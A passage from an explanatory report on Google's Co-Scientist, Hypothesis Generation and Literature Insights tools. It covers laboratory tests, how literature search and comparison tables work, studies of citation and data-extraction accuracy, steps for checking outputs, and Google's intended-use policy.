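Peltz has said that, in a small comparison for liver fibrosis, he tested two drugs of his own choice alongside three chosen by Co-Scientist, and that neither of his worked. This is the most direct evidence that the system can choose better than an expert, and Peltz had good reason to favour his own choices. But if the two drugs that worked had been distributed at random among the five, both would have been among the system's three in 30% of cases. The comparison would have to be several times larger to rule out luck.

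The bacterial test did not compare the system with other experts, such as microbiologists from another laboratory who had read the 2023 paper. In a future test, a group with an unpublished result could easily send the question to several outside specialists as well as to the system, then see which answer is closest to the result.

The number of problems Google and its partners have tried also matters. Kohli and Matias say the company collaborates with more than 100 institutions to validate its science tools. With that many projects, some striking matches are likely even if most runs produce nothing useful, and those matches are the most likely to be published in a journal. Prospective users would learn more from a count of all the hypotheses partners tested, including the failures, than from another success story.

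### The August 2026 extension

In the *Nature* paper, Gottweis and colleagues wrote that connecting Co-Scientist to automated laboratory equipment might one day create a closed loop, in which the system proposes an experiment, receives the result and plans the next one. Three months later, in August, a large team at Google reported steps in that direction. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes an extended version of Co-Scientist that also helps to carry out experiments and writes papers about them. The tests went beyond medicine, so they are relevant to the physicists, chemists and computer scientists whom Google also invites to use Hypothesis Generation.

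In a materials science test, the team connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor for chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react to leave a thin layer of material on a surface. The system had to design a safe way to produce MXenes, layered materials made from metals and carbon or nitrogen. Chemists are interested in them for batteries and electronics, but the usual production method involves hydrofluoric acid, which is extremely dangerous.

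The reactor produced a flat, layered material that resembles a well-known MXene, Ti3C2Tx, in important respects. The result is promising, but the team has not yet confirmed how the material's atoms are arranged, so it may turn out to be a different layered compound.

A second experiment had a clearer outcome. The system used Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that spends longer on hard problems, and took minutes to adapt growth recipes to a particular laboratory's equipment. The team then grew single-layer films of three semiconductors, MoS2, MoSe2 and WS2, each on the first attempt.

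Other laboratories had already made all three films, so the system's achievement was getting a recipe to work in an unfamiliar setup, not discovering a new material. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, an essay on AI agents in science, models have plenty of textbook knowledge but lack the craft that scientists build up through years of practice and failure. Growing thin films depends heavily on this craft, because a recipe that works in one furnace often fails in another. The three first-time successes suggest that a model can make up for some of the missing experience, at least for materials with an extensive literature.

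Co-Scientist also predicted how engineered *E. coli* would swarm, or spread across a surface as a group. The pattern of the swarm changes with the dose of IPTG, a chemical that biologists use to switch on genes. From a small number of images, the system predicted the patterns over a range of doses, and its predictions matched measurements that the laboratory had made but not published.

Like the phage-tail test, this one checked the system's answers against unpublished results. It is stricter in one way, because the system had to get quantities right, and numbers are harder to interpret generously than statements about mechanisms. It is also a narrower task. Patterns that change smoothly with the dose can be estimated from neighbouring doses, so the system should be compared with a simple curve fitted to the same images. Doing better than the curve would show that the system had used some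 knowledge of how the bacteria behave.

In computer science, the system designed a method that uses more test-time compute to answer health questions. The method outperformed six leading models on the Hard and Professional versions of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models handle medical conversations. Doctors who did not know which system had written each answer also found less potential for harm in the method's answers.

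This experiment has the best comparison group of any with Co-Scientist. The competing models were strong, and the doctors' judgement came from outside the system. But part of the advantage may come from the extra computation, so the fairest comparison would be with one of the six models given the same amount. The problem also suits an AI system unusually well, since a computer can score each new design immediately, while the leukaemia team had to grow cells.

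### The blinded study of generated papers

The extended system can take a project all the way to a manuscript. A fluent paper with invented results or copied passages could waste reviewers' time and mislead readers, so the team added what it calls reliability modules and tested them in a double-blind study. Thirty experts wrote 450 reviews of papers that the system had generated from start to finish.

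Schmidgall reports that the modules reduced hallucination and plagiarism and made the research safer. The number of reviews makes the study much larger than the expert evaluation in the *Nature* paper, and the reviewers did not know which papers had the extra checks, so they could not favour those papers.

The study tests whether the modules improve the papers. Even with fewer hallucinations, a paper can still contain false statements, and reviewers can miss an invented result if it looks plausible and they do not repeat the work. A scientist considering submitting such a paper would need to know how many errors remain, and would still have to check the data and references personally.

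### Does Hypothesis Generation include the extension?

Google has not announced that Hypothesis Generation includes the extended system, and the available descriptions suggest that it doesn't. Schmidgall calls the extended system a "specialized configuration" of Co-Scientist. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced Hypothesis Generation in May as a way for individual researchers to use the system described in the *Nature* paper. In late August, Google's help page had no instructions for connecting a reactor, uploading images for a prediction or generating a manuscript.

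Google could add some parts to the product without announcing them, especially a newer model or better checks against hallucination. It is less likely to add the laboratory connection, because that requires equipment most users do not own and people who can run it safely. A materials scientist with access to Hypothesis Generation can still describe the furnace and available gases in the research goal and ask for a recipe. The three semiconductor films give some reason to think the recipe could be worth trying, but the team that grew them used a different configuration and had its own specialists at the reactor.

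## How Literature Insights searches, compares and summarises papers

Google has published much less about Literature Insights than about Hypothesis Generation. Kohli and Matias describe it in one paragraph, and Matias (2026) describes it in one sentence in *A New Era of Discovery*. The Intended Use Policy covers it together with the other science experiments. Google does not seem to have published a help page for it, and few users seem to have written about it in detail.

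NotebookLM's fuller documentation is the best available guide to the chat and output formats in Literature Insights, though Google may have changed some features when it adapted them.

### Searching for papers

Kohli and Matias write that the tool "searches scientific literature" but don't name the index of papers it uses. Google Scholar would be an obvious choice because Google runs it, but the company hasn't confirmed that the tool uses it. The choice of index matters most to people outside medicine, because an index like PubMed covers biomedical research well but would miss much of materials science or computing.

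Google also hasn't stated whether the tool reads whole papers or only their abstracts. In the policy, Google writes that the science experiments can analyse "publicly available scientific literature". That could mean only open-access papers, or also the abstracts of subscription papers, which anyone can read. An abstract usually gives the main result but often leaves out the temperatures, doses and failed conditions that make a comparison table useful.

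Subscription papers may be a particular problem for Literature Insights. Google Scholar's Quick Read feature gives a short presentation of a paper focused on the user's question, but only if the user has access to the paper. Google worked with publishers to make Quick Read available for subscribed articles. Literature Insights might need similar arrangements, but Google has not mentioned any.

A user can test in a few minutes whether Literature Insights reads the full text of subscription papers. The test is to ask for a detail rarely given in abstracts, such as fermentation temperature, across several open-access and several subscription papers. If the tool fills in the temperature only for the open-access papers, it is probably reading just the abstracts of the subscription ones.

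### Building the corpus

Kohli and Matias call the collection a "curated corpus", which suggests that the researcher decides which search results to keep. They don't give a maximum size. Paid NotebookLM plans allow between 100 and 600 documents per notebook, but Literature Insights may have a different limit.

The results depend on which papers the researcher collects. If the wine-yeast group from the earlier example collects only papers on sugar-transport proteins, the chat will have no information about membrane damage, and transport will look like the only explanation. The group should search separately for each rival explanation. It should also check for duplicates, because a preprint and the journal version of the same study would take up two rows and make one experiment look like two.

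NotebookLM can sort a notebook's sources by topic once there are at least five, according to Google's *Create a notebook in NotebookLM*. If Literature Insights has the same feature, researchers could use it to quickly notice when nearly all the papers favour one explanation.

NotebookLM also lets people upload their own PDFs, websites and audio files. Kohli and Matias don't mention uploads to Literature Insights. If it doesn't accept uploads, a group could not add its own unpublished results or papers it had downloaded through a university library.

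### Choosing columns and comparing papers

A comparison table has a row for each paper and a column for each attribute the researcher chooses. The tool then looks in each paper for the value of each attribute. Kohli and Matias describe the attributes as "custom" and "searchable", so a user can presumably filter the table.

The best columns hold a short piece of information that most of the papers are likely to contain. A column headed "Findings" would give the researcher a paragraph to read in every cell, whereas "Highest alcohol level tested, as a percentage" gives numbers that are easy to sort. In NotebookLM, users can describe the rows and columns they want in a prompt box. If Literature Insights accepts similar instructions, it would help to ask it to write "not measured" only when a paper makes that clear, and to leave the cell blank when it finds nothing.

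Suppose the yeast group has collected five papers on how alcohol affects the uptake of fructose, the sugar that strain A leaves behind. The papers and results are invented.

| Paper | Highest alcohol tested | Fructose uptake at that level | Sugar-transport proteins | Cell membrane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | Slightly lower | No change | Intact |
| B | 12% | Half the normal rate | Down by a third | Intact |
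| C | 14% | Almost none | | Leaking |
| D | 14% | Almost none | | Some damage |
| E | 10% | Slightly lower | No change | |

Fructose uptake falls as the alcohol level rises, which would be hard to notice when reading the papers one at a time over several weeks. The second column suggests why the findings on transport proteins in Papers A and B seem to conflict. The alcohol level was higher in Paper B, and the proteins may only start to disappear above about 10% alcohol.

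The policy lists finding contradictions as one purpose of the science experiments. Many apparent contradictions between papers come from differences in method like this one, so a summary that reports "mixed evidence" may just be missing the column that would explain it. The group should also add a column for the yeast strain, because a difference in strain between papers A and B could explain the disagreement equally well.

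### Asking questions in chat

The researcher can then ask about the corpus in a chat. The usual method for answering such questions, grounding by retrieval, has four steps:

1. Software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long.
2. A model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The software turns the question into an embedding too, and picks the passages whose embeddings are most similar.
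4. A language model receives the question and those passages, then writes an answer with links to the passages it used.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

Similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's embedding and p is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths when each is treated as an arrow. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (0.9, 0.4), a passage at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.97 and a passage at (0.1, 1.0) has a similarity of 0.50, so the software would choose the first.

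This method can match a question to a passage that uses different words. The question "Does alcohol slow fructose uptake?" shares no important word with "ethanol inhibited hexose transport" but means nearly the same thing, since fructose is a hexose sugar.

Google documents some of this process for NotebookLM. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, the chat uses either all the sources or the subset the user has selected, along with the earlier conversation. Its answers contain citations, which Google's *Introducing NotebookLM* describes as showing the most relevant quotes from the sources. When a source is very short, NotebookLM cites the whole document instead of a passage.

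That last detail suggests that NotebookLM divides longer documents into passages, but this is an inference, as is its use of embeddings. Gemini models can accept very long prompts, so NotebookLM may sometimes give them entire papers. Literature Insights probably works the same way as NotebookLM.

If the chat retrieves passages, it should work well for a question like "What happened to fructose uptake at 14% alcohol?", because papers C and D each contain a passage with the answer. "Which papers did not measure transport proteins?" is much harder. Papers rarely list what they did not measure, and a search for similar passages will mostly return papers that did measure the proteins. A table is better for that kind of question because the tool has to look for a value in every paper.

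Splitting a paper can also separate a result from its experimental conditions. One passage may report that uptake fell by half, while the yeast strain and temperature appear a page earlier. The tool could then quote the result correctly but apply it to the wrong strain. Anyone relying on an answer should open the citation and read the text around it.

Limiting a question to one or two papers can also help. In NotebookLM, users do this by deselecting the other sources. Starting a new conversation for an important question is a sensible precaution, because a mistaken assumption in an early message could influence later answers.

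### What an empty cell can mean

Kohli and Matias write that Literature Insights can help identify research gaps. In the yeast table, the column on transport proteins is the obvious place to look for one. Papers A, B and E have values there, but none tested more than 12% alcohol. Papers C and D tested up to 14%, but their entries in that column are blank.

Strain A stops fermenting at about 13% alcohol, and the table suggests that nobody has measured the transport proteins at that level. This would be a good gap to find because the experiment is feasible, since most of strain A's cells are still alive when fermentation stops, and the result would help to separate the transport explanation from membrane damage.

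But the cells may be blank because the tool failed to extract measurements that exist. Paper C might report the proteins in a supplementary spreadsheet that the tool didn't open, or show them only in a graph. It might also discuss HXT3, a gene for one of the transport proteins, without using the words in the column heading.

The search may also have missed a sixth paper that contains the answer. It could be behind a paywall or in a doctoral thesis. Much research on wine is in French, Spanish or Italian, and an English search might not find it. The paper might also be about the same problem in brewing yeast and never mention wine.

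As a hypothetical example, suppose one published paper contains the missing measurement, the search finds 80% of relevant papers, and the tool correctly fills 90% of the cells it should. The measurement then has a 72% chance of appearing in the table (0.8 × 0.9), and a 28% chance of being left out, in which case the researcher will see a gap that does not exist. Perfect extraction would reduce that 28% only to 20%, while a perfect search would reduce it to 10%.

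With two such papers, the chance of missing both is about 8% if the errors are independent. A false gap is therefore most likely when only one or two groups have done the experiment. Researchers are also most likely to believe such a gap, because an unusual experiment might not have been done before.

Checking the yeast gap would not take long. The group could search papers C and D and their supplements for "transport" and "HXT", look through the papers that cite them, and then search again using the gene names and the word "brewing". If the gap is still there, a colleague who works on yeast transport might know whether anyone has tried the experiment and failed.

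Some real gaps in the table aren't worth filling. Paper E tested 10% but has no entry for the cell membrane. Papers A and B found intact membranes at 9% and 12%, so measuring the membrane at 10% would probably teach the group nothing.

### Reports, slides and recordings

Researchers can turn the corpus into reports, slide decks, infographics, and audio and video overviews. Google hasn't listed the file formats that Literature Insights exports, or said whether researchers can download the comparison table.

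NotebookLM users can export a report to Google Docs and a data table to Google Sheets, where the table fills the first tab and any citations fill the second. Wuellner and Bin Shafqat added more formats with the June 2026 upgrade, including PDF, Word, PowerPoint, Excel and CSV. Their list doesn't include BibTeX or RIS, the formats that reference managers such as Zotero use to import papers, so researchers may have to add the papers separately.

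The table is probably the most useful export for a scientist, because colleagues can divide up the rows and check each value against the paper. However, if Literature Insights works like NotebookLM, changes in an exported file do not carry back to the notebook. If the yeast group corrected a cell in Google Sheets and then asked NotebookLM for slides, the slides could repeat the original mistake. Sharing permissions do not carry over either, so the group would need to set them again for the exported file.

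The other formats are more convenient but harder to check. A listener can't click on a citation in an audio overview while driving. An infographic has room for "Alcohol blocks fructose uptake" but perhaps not for the strains and alcohol levels it depends on. These formats make sense for learning about an unfamiliar field or explaining a finding that someone has already checked.

NotebookLM also lets users see the prompt that produced many of its outputs. A researcher who plans to use a generated report in a review should save this prompt with the list of papers, so that others can see what the tool was asked to do.

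### What it adds to Data Tables and Scholar Labs

Google already had products that did most of these jobs. Google's *Organize your insights with Data Tables in NotebookLM* (2025) describes using Data Tables to collect study years, sample sizes and statistics from clinical trials across several papers. Literature Insights does nearly the same thing with its tables, so its main addition was the literature search.

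NotebookLM has partly caught up since the June upgrade let it search the web for sources. In Google's own comparison, the new version beat the old one 78.2% of the time at web research and finding sources, its highest win rate among the categories that Wuellner and Bin Shafqat report separately. A web search is still less precise than a search limited to scientific papers, since it can return news stories and company pages.

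Google may also bring a similar table to NotebookLM. TestingCatalog's *Google tests literature review matrix tool for NotebookLM* described a feature called "Lit Review" that would arrange a user's sources in a grid by theme, argument or method. No one could use the feature when the report was published, apparently in June 2026.

Scholar Labs, which Google (2025) introduced in November 2025, breaks a detailed question into topics and relationships, searches Google Scholar for all of them, and picks out the papers that answer the question as a whole. For a question about caffeine and short-term memory, it could look for papers on caffeine intake, on memory retention and on how the effects vary with age. It then briefly explains how each paper helps answer the question. A Google Scholar spokesperson told infoDOCKET (2025) that these explanations come from the full text when it is available.

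Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tried to work out how Scholar Labs finds papers. His "best speculation" is that it runs about ten versions of the search, combines the results into one list and then has a language model judge the papers one by one. He considered the results much more accurate than those of an ordinary Google Scholar search, though they included some irrelevant papers.

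| | Literature Insights | NotebookLM with Data Tables | Scholar Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the papers come from | A literature search; index not stated | The user's files or a web search | Google Scholar |
| Text it works from | Not stated | The sources in the notebook | Full text when available |
| Comparison table | Yes, with custom columns | Yes, with custom columns | None described |
| Follow-up questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
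| Table export | Not stated | Google Sheets | None described |
| Access | Google selects applicants | Generally available | Any signed-in user |

The main advantage of Literature Insights is that it puts the search, table and chat in one place. People without access can get most of the same result by finding papers in Scholar Labs, downloading them, adding them to NotebookLM and creating a data table. This takes longer, but they know which index they have searched, and they can include subscription papers if their library's licence allows it.

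Google offers Dataset Curator in Antigravity for collecting large numbers of measurements, which none of these products is designed to do. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Google Antigravity Adds Citation Checks and Data Extraction* that it extracts values from PDF tables and from supplementary Excel files with several tabs, and lets researchers trace each value back to its source. Google DeepMind says this can reduce weeks of work to hours. Dataset Curator would be the better tool for finding paper C's protein measurements if they were in a supplementary spreadsheet. Google is offering 10,000 scientists free use of Antigravity's highest usage tier, according to its Gemini for Science page.

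### From a table to a research goal

A verified gap in the literature is a good starting point for Hypothesis Generation. Google doesn't describe a way to import a table or corpus from Literature Insights, so the researcher has to include the important findings in the prompt or provide them during the interview.

The yeast group could use its table in three parts of the research goal:

| Element | What the group takes from the table |
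|---|---|
| Research Challenge | Fructose uptake almost stops at 14% alcohol in two studies. Explain why, and predict what happens to the transport proteins between 12% and 14%. |
| Focus Area | Loss of transport proteins; damage to the cell membrane; the two acting together |
| Preferences | Propose experiments that measure proteins and membrane damage in the same cells. We have found no measurement of the proteins above 12% alcohol. |

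The last sentence deliberately uses the cautious wording "We have found no measurement" so that the system can still look for one. "Nobody has measured the proteins above 12%" would present the gap as certain, and the system might build hypotheses on that claim.

The table also helps the group improve its original goal, which listed bacterial signals as a focus area. None of the five papers covers them, but that isn't evidence against the idea, because the group searched for papers on alcohol and sugar uptake. Before dropping bacterial signals, the group should search for them separately or run the goal both with and without them.

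Hypothesis Generation does its own literature search, which gives the group another chance to find a missed paper. This search is only a partial check, since both tools come from Google and may have trouble with the same paywalled or foreign-language papers. After the run, the group can use NotebookLM to check the goal report against the papers from the table.

Google may soon make it easier to move between the tools. On its Gemini for Science page, it describes a plan to bring the early Labs science experiments together in "one shared workbench". The page doesn't list the experiments, but Literature Insights is probably one of them. A shared workbench could let a researcher send a table straight to Hypothesis Generation, which would make it even more important to check the blank cells first.

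## Whether the citations and summaries can be trusted

Kohli and Matias write that the claims in Hypothesis Generation are "deeply verified and supported by clickable citations". They give no error rate and don't explain what the verification involves. They probably mean the deep verification review, but as the ALS sample showed, a claim can pass that review and still be poorly supported.

Google's Intended Use Policy, last changed three weeks before the announcement, is more cautious. It says users "must independently verify all claims and data points" against the citations and other evidence. Researchers should follow the policy.

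Neither Google nor anyone else seems to have published accuracy figures for either tool, such as how many citations in a goal report support the sentences they are attached to, or how many cells in a Literature Insights table match the papers. The closest evidence comes from tests of NotebookLM and of similar tools from other companies.

### What a clickable link can expose

A citation or summary can mislead a researcher in four ways. The examples in this table continue the invented wine-yeast project.

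| Failure | Example | Does clicking the link expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The report cites a paper on yeast sugar transport that nobody wrote | Usually, and within seconds |
| The source exists but does not support the claim | The report cites a test at 9% alcohol as evidence about 13% | Only if the researcher reads the relevant passage |
| The summary is fair but the paper is unreliable | The report correctly describes a result that other laboratories could not repeat | No |
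| The search missed a relevant paper | A doctoral thesis has already ruled out the idea | No, because there is no link to click |

Clickable links therefore help most with invented sources. Turner (2026) writes in *Agent Skill* that language models fabricate references much less than they used to. Searching the literature should reduce the problem further, because the tool can copy a reference from a search result instead of generating one.

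The other three failures take longer to find. A working link may make them harder to notice if readers take it as a sign that somebody has checked the claim.

### Real papers, wrong claims

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues tested NotebookLM on papers whose contents they already knew. Schultz had led a published review of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The researchers gave all 102 PDFs to NotebookLM and to two coding agents that run on the user's computer, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

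The plume was a substantial part of 18 articles, and the other 84 mentioned it only in passing. All three tools correctly identified the 18, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. A researcher who trusted those labels would have read 52 to 84 articles closely instead of 18. The same mistake in a goal report could lead it to cite a paper as evidence for an idea that the paper only briefly mentions.

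An altered or invented quotation can be harder to notice than an invented source, because the link works and the paper is about the right subject. A common automatic check compares the embedding of a quotation with embeddings of passages from the paper, but an invented quotation on the right topic can pass. *ResearchQA* (2026), a test of how well models answer questions about scientific papers, therefore checks whether the cited passage appears in the paper instead. Requiring an exact match may reject a genuine quotation, however, because software often garbles text when extracting it from a PDF.

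For longer answers, researchers often measure citation accuracy with two figures, which *SciAtlas* (2026) defines. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that have suitable ones. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement and are necessary. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Large Knowledge Model* (2026) reports F1 scores of 58.7 and 61.4 for a new system on two sets of research questions. A system with 70% precision and 50% recall would score about 58. The score falls not only when a citation is false but also when a statement lacks a citation or has an unnecessary one, and another model does the judging, so these results don't mean that four in ten citations are false. Still, at these scores, a well-written answer can easily have gaps in its support.

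Co-Scientist probably has such gaps too, since Gottweis and colleagues plan to improve its citation recall. They also want future agents to trace claims to specific figures or data within a paper. Until then, a user may have to search a long article for the sentence or graph behind a claim.

The results for whole summaries are more encouraging. Al Kalbani and colleagues had each of their three tools write a synthesis of the 102 articles, and two experts scored the syntheses without knowing which tool wrote each one. The experts found them largely accurate but not very insightful. One expert, Schultz, may have compared the insights with those in his own review. He was also unusually well placed to notice errors, so his judgement of accuracy deserves more weight.

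### How errors add up in a table

A small error rate can produce many mistakes in a large table. If Literature Insights filled in 95% of cells correctly, a table of 40 papers and 6 columns would have 240 cells and about 12 errors:

Expected errors = papers × columns × (1 − accuracy)

The errors would probably affect more papers than a researcher expects. If each of six entries in a row had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in the row would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

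| Accuracy per cell | Expected wrong cells out of 240 | Expected papers with an error, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 12 | 11 |
| 90% | 24 | 19 |
| 80% | 48 | 30 |

Twelve errors might not matter to someone who wants a rough picture of a field. They could ruin a meta-analysis, which combines the numbers from many studies into one estimate, especially if one error moved a decimal point.

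The 95% is only an assumption, and published results vary widely. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 36 studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The models extracted 14 background items from each study, such as its design and participants, and outcomes such as the number of deaths. Two reviewers compared the models' answers with data extracted by people.

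| Model | Background cells without errors | Outcome cells without errors |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% |

The background figures are generous, because the reviewers counted a cell as free of errors if about 80% of its information was right. The outcome figures are based on a stricter standard, which may account for part of the difference. Outcomes are also harder to extract, because the model has to find the number for the right patient group and time point.

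The models date from 2024, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for Literature Insights, but the kinds of error may have changed less. Missing and incorrect values made up 91.4% of all errors, while invented values were fairly rare. In the first session, about 96% of Gemini's outcome errors were missing values. When the researchers asked Gemini to review its answer, its average accuracy on outcomes rose from 27.8% to 63%, so many of the missing values were there to find. An empty cell that looks like a research gap may therefore be a value the tool missed.

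Elicit, a commercial tool that builds tables from papers, is a closer match for Literature Insights. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* compared Elicit's answers with the data in published reviews of glaucoma research. Of 1,274 answers, 51.4% were accurate, 13.7% were correct but lacked necessary detail, 22.4% were missing, and 12.5% were wrong. ChatPDF, which answers questions about uploaded papers, did slightly better, with 60.3% accurate. The study dates from 2025, and either product may have improved since.

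The systematic review *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare* reports a more favourable result. Four authors checked the fields that NotebookLM had extracted for it and found few discrepancies, most of them minor numerical ones. They give no count, so "few" could mean 1% or 5%, which would be about 2 or 12 errors in a table of 240 cells.

Comparing answers from two models may help. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review of earlier studies, reports that a single model was about 80% accurate, while answers on which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed were 94% accurate. A researcher could fill the same table with two tools and first check the cells that differ. But even if the tools agreed on all 240 cells, about 14 would still be wrong at 94% accuracy, and the comparison would not reveal them.

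### Papers the search never finds

Al Kalbani and colleagues also asked five AI tools to find the 102 articles. Codex found the most, 42, and the five tools together found 57. Google's Gemini Deep Research reported 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19. NotebookLM also searched, but it used the public dataset from Schultz's review despite an instruction not to, and the researchers did not score it.

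This was a hard test because the tools had to find an exact phrase even in articles that mentioned it only once. Most scientists would not mind missing a passing mention, so the 18 substantial articles are a fairer measure. Each tool found between 4 and 12 of them, which means even the best one missed a third.

Limited access to articles caused much of the problem. When the researchers signed in to their university library and reran Codex and Claude Code with the same prompt, Codex went from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code from 15 to 79.

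Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist's reliance on open-access literature is a limitation. The weather study suggests how much the system could miss, though the amount will vary by field. Google hasn't described a way to connect a library account to Hypothesis Generation or Literature Insights, so users can't currently fix the problem as Al Kalbani and colleagues did.

The tools can also miss free articles. The American Meteorological Society makes its journal articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles until the researchers signed in. Many articles in the journal *Weather* from before about 2005 are online only as scanned images, so their text can't be searched. The five tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019, so an idea that looks new may have been tested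 25 years ago.

The number of results also depends on the index. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 183 results in Google Scholar, which covers full texts, and 11 in Web of Science, which covers only titles, abstracts and keywords.

A library account doesn't give access to unpublished experiments. Gottweis and colleagues say that Co-Scientist lacks access to negative results, and this can distort the evidence even when every available paper is honest. Suppose 20 laboratories test a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of a misleading positive result. On average, one will get a positive result. If only that laboratory publishes, the tool will find one encouraging paper, summarise it accurately and provide a working link.

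### Unreliable and retracted papers

Gottweis and colleagues also acknowledge that the papers Co-Scientist reads are of mixed quality and sometimes contradict each other, so the system may pass on wrong or irreproducible findings. They hope that tracing claims to specific figures and data will reduce this risk. This would help a specialist notice a missing control or a graph based on three samples, but not determine whether the experiment would work a second time.

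One bad paper can affect several related hypotheses in a goal report. If the top four ideas in the yeast group's report all cited the same measurement of transport proteins, the group should check that measurement first.

Retracted papers are a related problem, which Gottweis and colleagues leave out of their list of limitations. A journal retracts a paper to withdraw its support for the findings, whether because of honest error or fraud. The journal's page normally carries a notice, but copies on other websites may not, and an earlier preprint can stay online unchanged. Google does not seem to have said whether either tool excludes retracted work.

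Improving the model's writing won't solve these problems. The reliability modules that Schmidgall tested in August reduced hallucination and plagiarism in generated papers, and the Reflection agent's search tools helped it recognise published ideas, but neither result shows that the system can identify false published findings.

### Citation Checker and Dataset Curator

The two skills Google added to Antigravity on 1 December 2026 address some of these failures. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with tools, that an AI agent can follow. Citation Checker checks whether cited papers support the claims a text makes about them. Google also upgraded Paper Finder, a skill in the same Scientific Literature plugin.

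Dataset Curator extracts measurements from papers in three steps, according to Abdullahi. The first, schema alignment, involves both the scientist and the agent. A schema is the plan for a table, including what belongs in each column. Time spent on the schema could prevent some of the errors Oami and colleagues found, since their "incorrect" category included numbers from the wrong treatment group or time point.

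Google doesn't seem to have published an accuracy test of either skill, and outside researchers have had little time to run one. Google says Dataset Curator can cut weeks of work to hours, but that claim is about speed, so researchers still need to check a sample of its values.

Turner's checker, which is unrelated to Google's, gives some idea of what such a tool can catch. It runs in ChatGPT and Claude, among other products. It compares the citations in a manuscript with the reference list, looks up each reference in databases such as Crossref and PubMed, then tries to read each paper and judge whether it supports the claim. In an early draft of Turner's own article, it found that he had cited a 2009 paper on teaching and research when he meant a 2007 paper by the same two authors on collaboration. Both papers exist, so a check for invented references would have missed the mistake.

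That is a single example from the tool's maker, and it doesn't show how many errors the tool missed. But Turner's design would help with any subscription literature, because the user can supply a folder of PDFs for the checker to read.

A researcher with Antigravity could try Citation Checker on a downloaded goal report, although Google hasn't described that use. It might find invented sources and unsupported claims more quickly than a person would. It would be less help in identifying cited papers that are unreliable, and it can't find papers the report omitted.

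### How to check a report or table

Checking every sentence in a goal report would take too long, so it makes sense to begin with the claims that would change the decision if they were false. For the yeast group, one might be that alcohol makes transport proteins disappear from strain A's membrane. The group could then check each of these claims in five steps:

1. **Confirm that the source exists.** Open the link and compare the title, authors and year with the reference. If there is no working link, look up the title in Crossref or PubMed.
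2. **Find the passage that supports the claim.** Search the paper for a number or a few distinctive words, then read the text around them. Common problems include a different species or strain, a number from another treatment group, and a claim about causes based on a correlation.
3. **Judge the paper itself.** Look on the journal's page for a retraction or correction. Check the controls and the number of samples, and find out whether another laboratory has repeated the result.
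4. **Search for what is missing.** Sign in through a library and use an index that covers full texts. Include older papers and other names for the same idea.
5. **Ask someone in the field.** A colleague may know of a failed experiment that nobody published.

Quotations can make the second step faster. In the scoping review *Mental health, social determinants and One Health in skin neglected tropical diseases*, researchers told NotebookLM to provide verbatim quotations beside its summaries, then read the papers and checked both. A quotation from a language model can still be wrong, so a researcher should find it in the paper before relying on it.

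In a comparison table, the group should check every cell that affects its decision, including the blank ones, and then a random sample of the rest. If 20 random cells are all correct, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. The group would need to find about 60 random cells all correct to be fairly confident that the rate is below 5%. If the sample contains several errors in one column, the group should check the whole column, because a vague heading may have caused them all.

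Checking claims uses up some of the time that the tools save. Checking five important claims for each of three leading ideas, at ten minutes a claim, would take two and a half hours. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of findings about AI search tools, notes that writing prompts, screening results and verifying them can offset the time saved. Two and a half hours is little time for a laboratory about to spend months on an experiment, but checking two or three central claims may be enough for a quick look at an unfamiliar field.

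## Permitted uses and safeguards against dangerous research

Google's Intended Use Policy, dated 28 April 2026, sets the same rules for Hypothesis Generation and Literature Insights.

### What the policy permits

Scientific researchers may use the tools to summarise papers, fill in tables, find gaps and contradictions, and develop hypotheses and research plans. Google compares the tools to a brainstorming partner and does not intend them to automate the whole research process. It intends users to review and verify the output, then make a "meaningful modification" and adapt it to their own work before using it.

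Google does not explain how much a laboratory must modify a suggested experiment. If the wine-yeast group received a sound experiment that suited its equipment, changing it only to satisfy the policy would achieve nothing. The sensible reading is that a laboratory should adapt a general suggestion to its own strains, controls and equipment, which it would have to do anyway.

The policy also rules out relying on the tools in a way that "could expose humans to risk", including in research on human subjects. This can affect scientists outside medicine. If a run suggested adding an unusual nutrient to the grape juice, the yeast group could test it in a fermenter. But before asking a tasting panel to drink the wine, the group would need other evidence that it was safe and any ethical approval its institution requires.

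Google excludes clinical use of the tools and warns against relying on them for individual medical advice. In the Co-Scientist preprint, however, Gottweis and colleagues suggested that the system's output could help doctors apply to give an experimental drug to a single patient who had run out of standard treatments. A doctor who relied on Hypothesis Generation for such an application would be going beyond its intended use, even if the tool's report cited good evidence.

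Most of the policy describes what Google intends. The only requirement it places on users with the word "must" is verification, though it also makes them responsible for all further testing. Google can change the policy at any time, so a laboratory starting a long project should save a dated copy.

### The terms for Google Cloud customers

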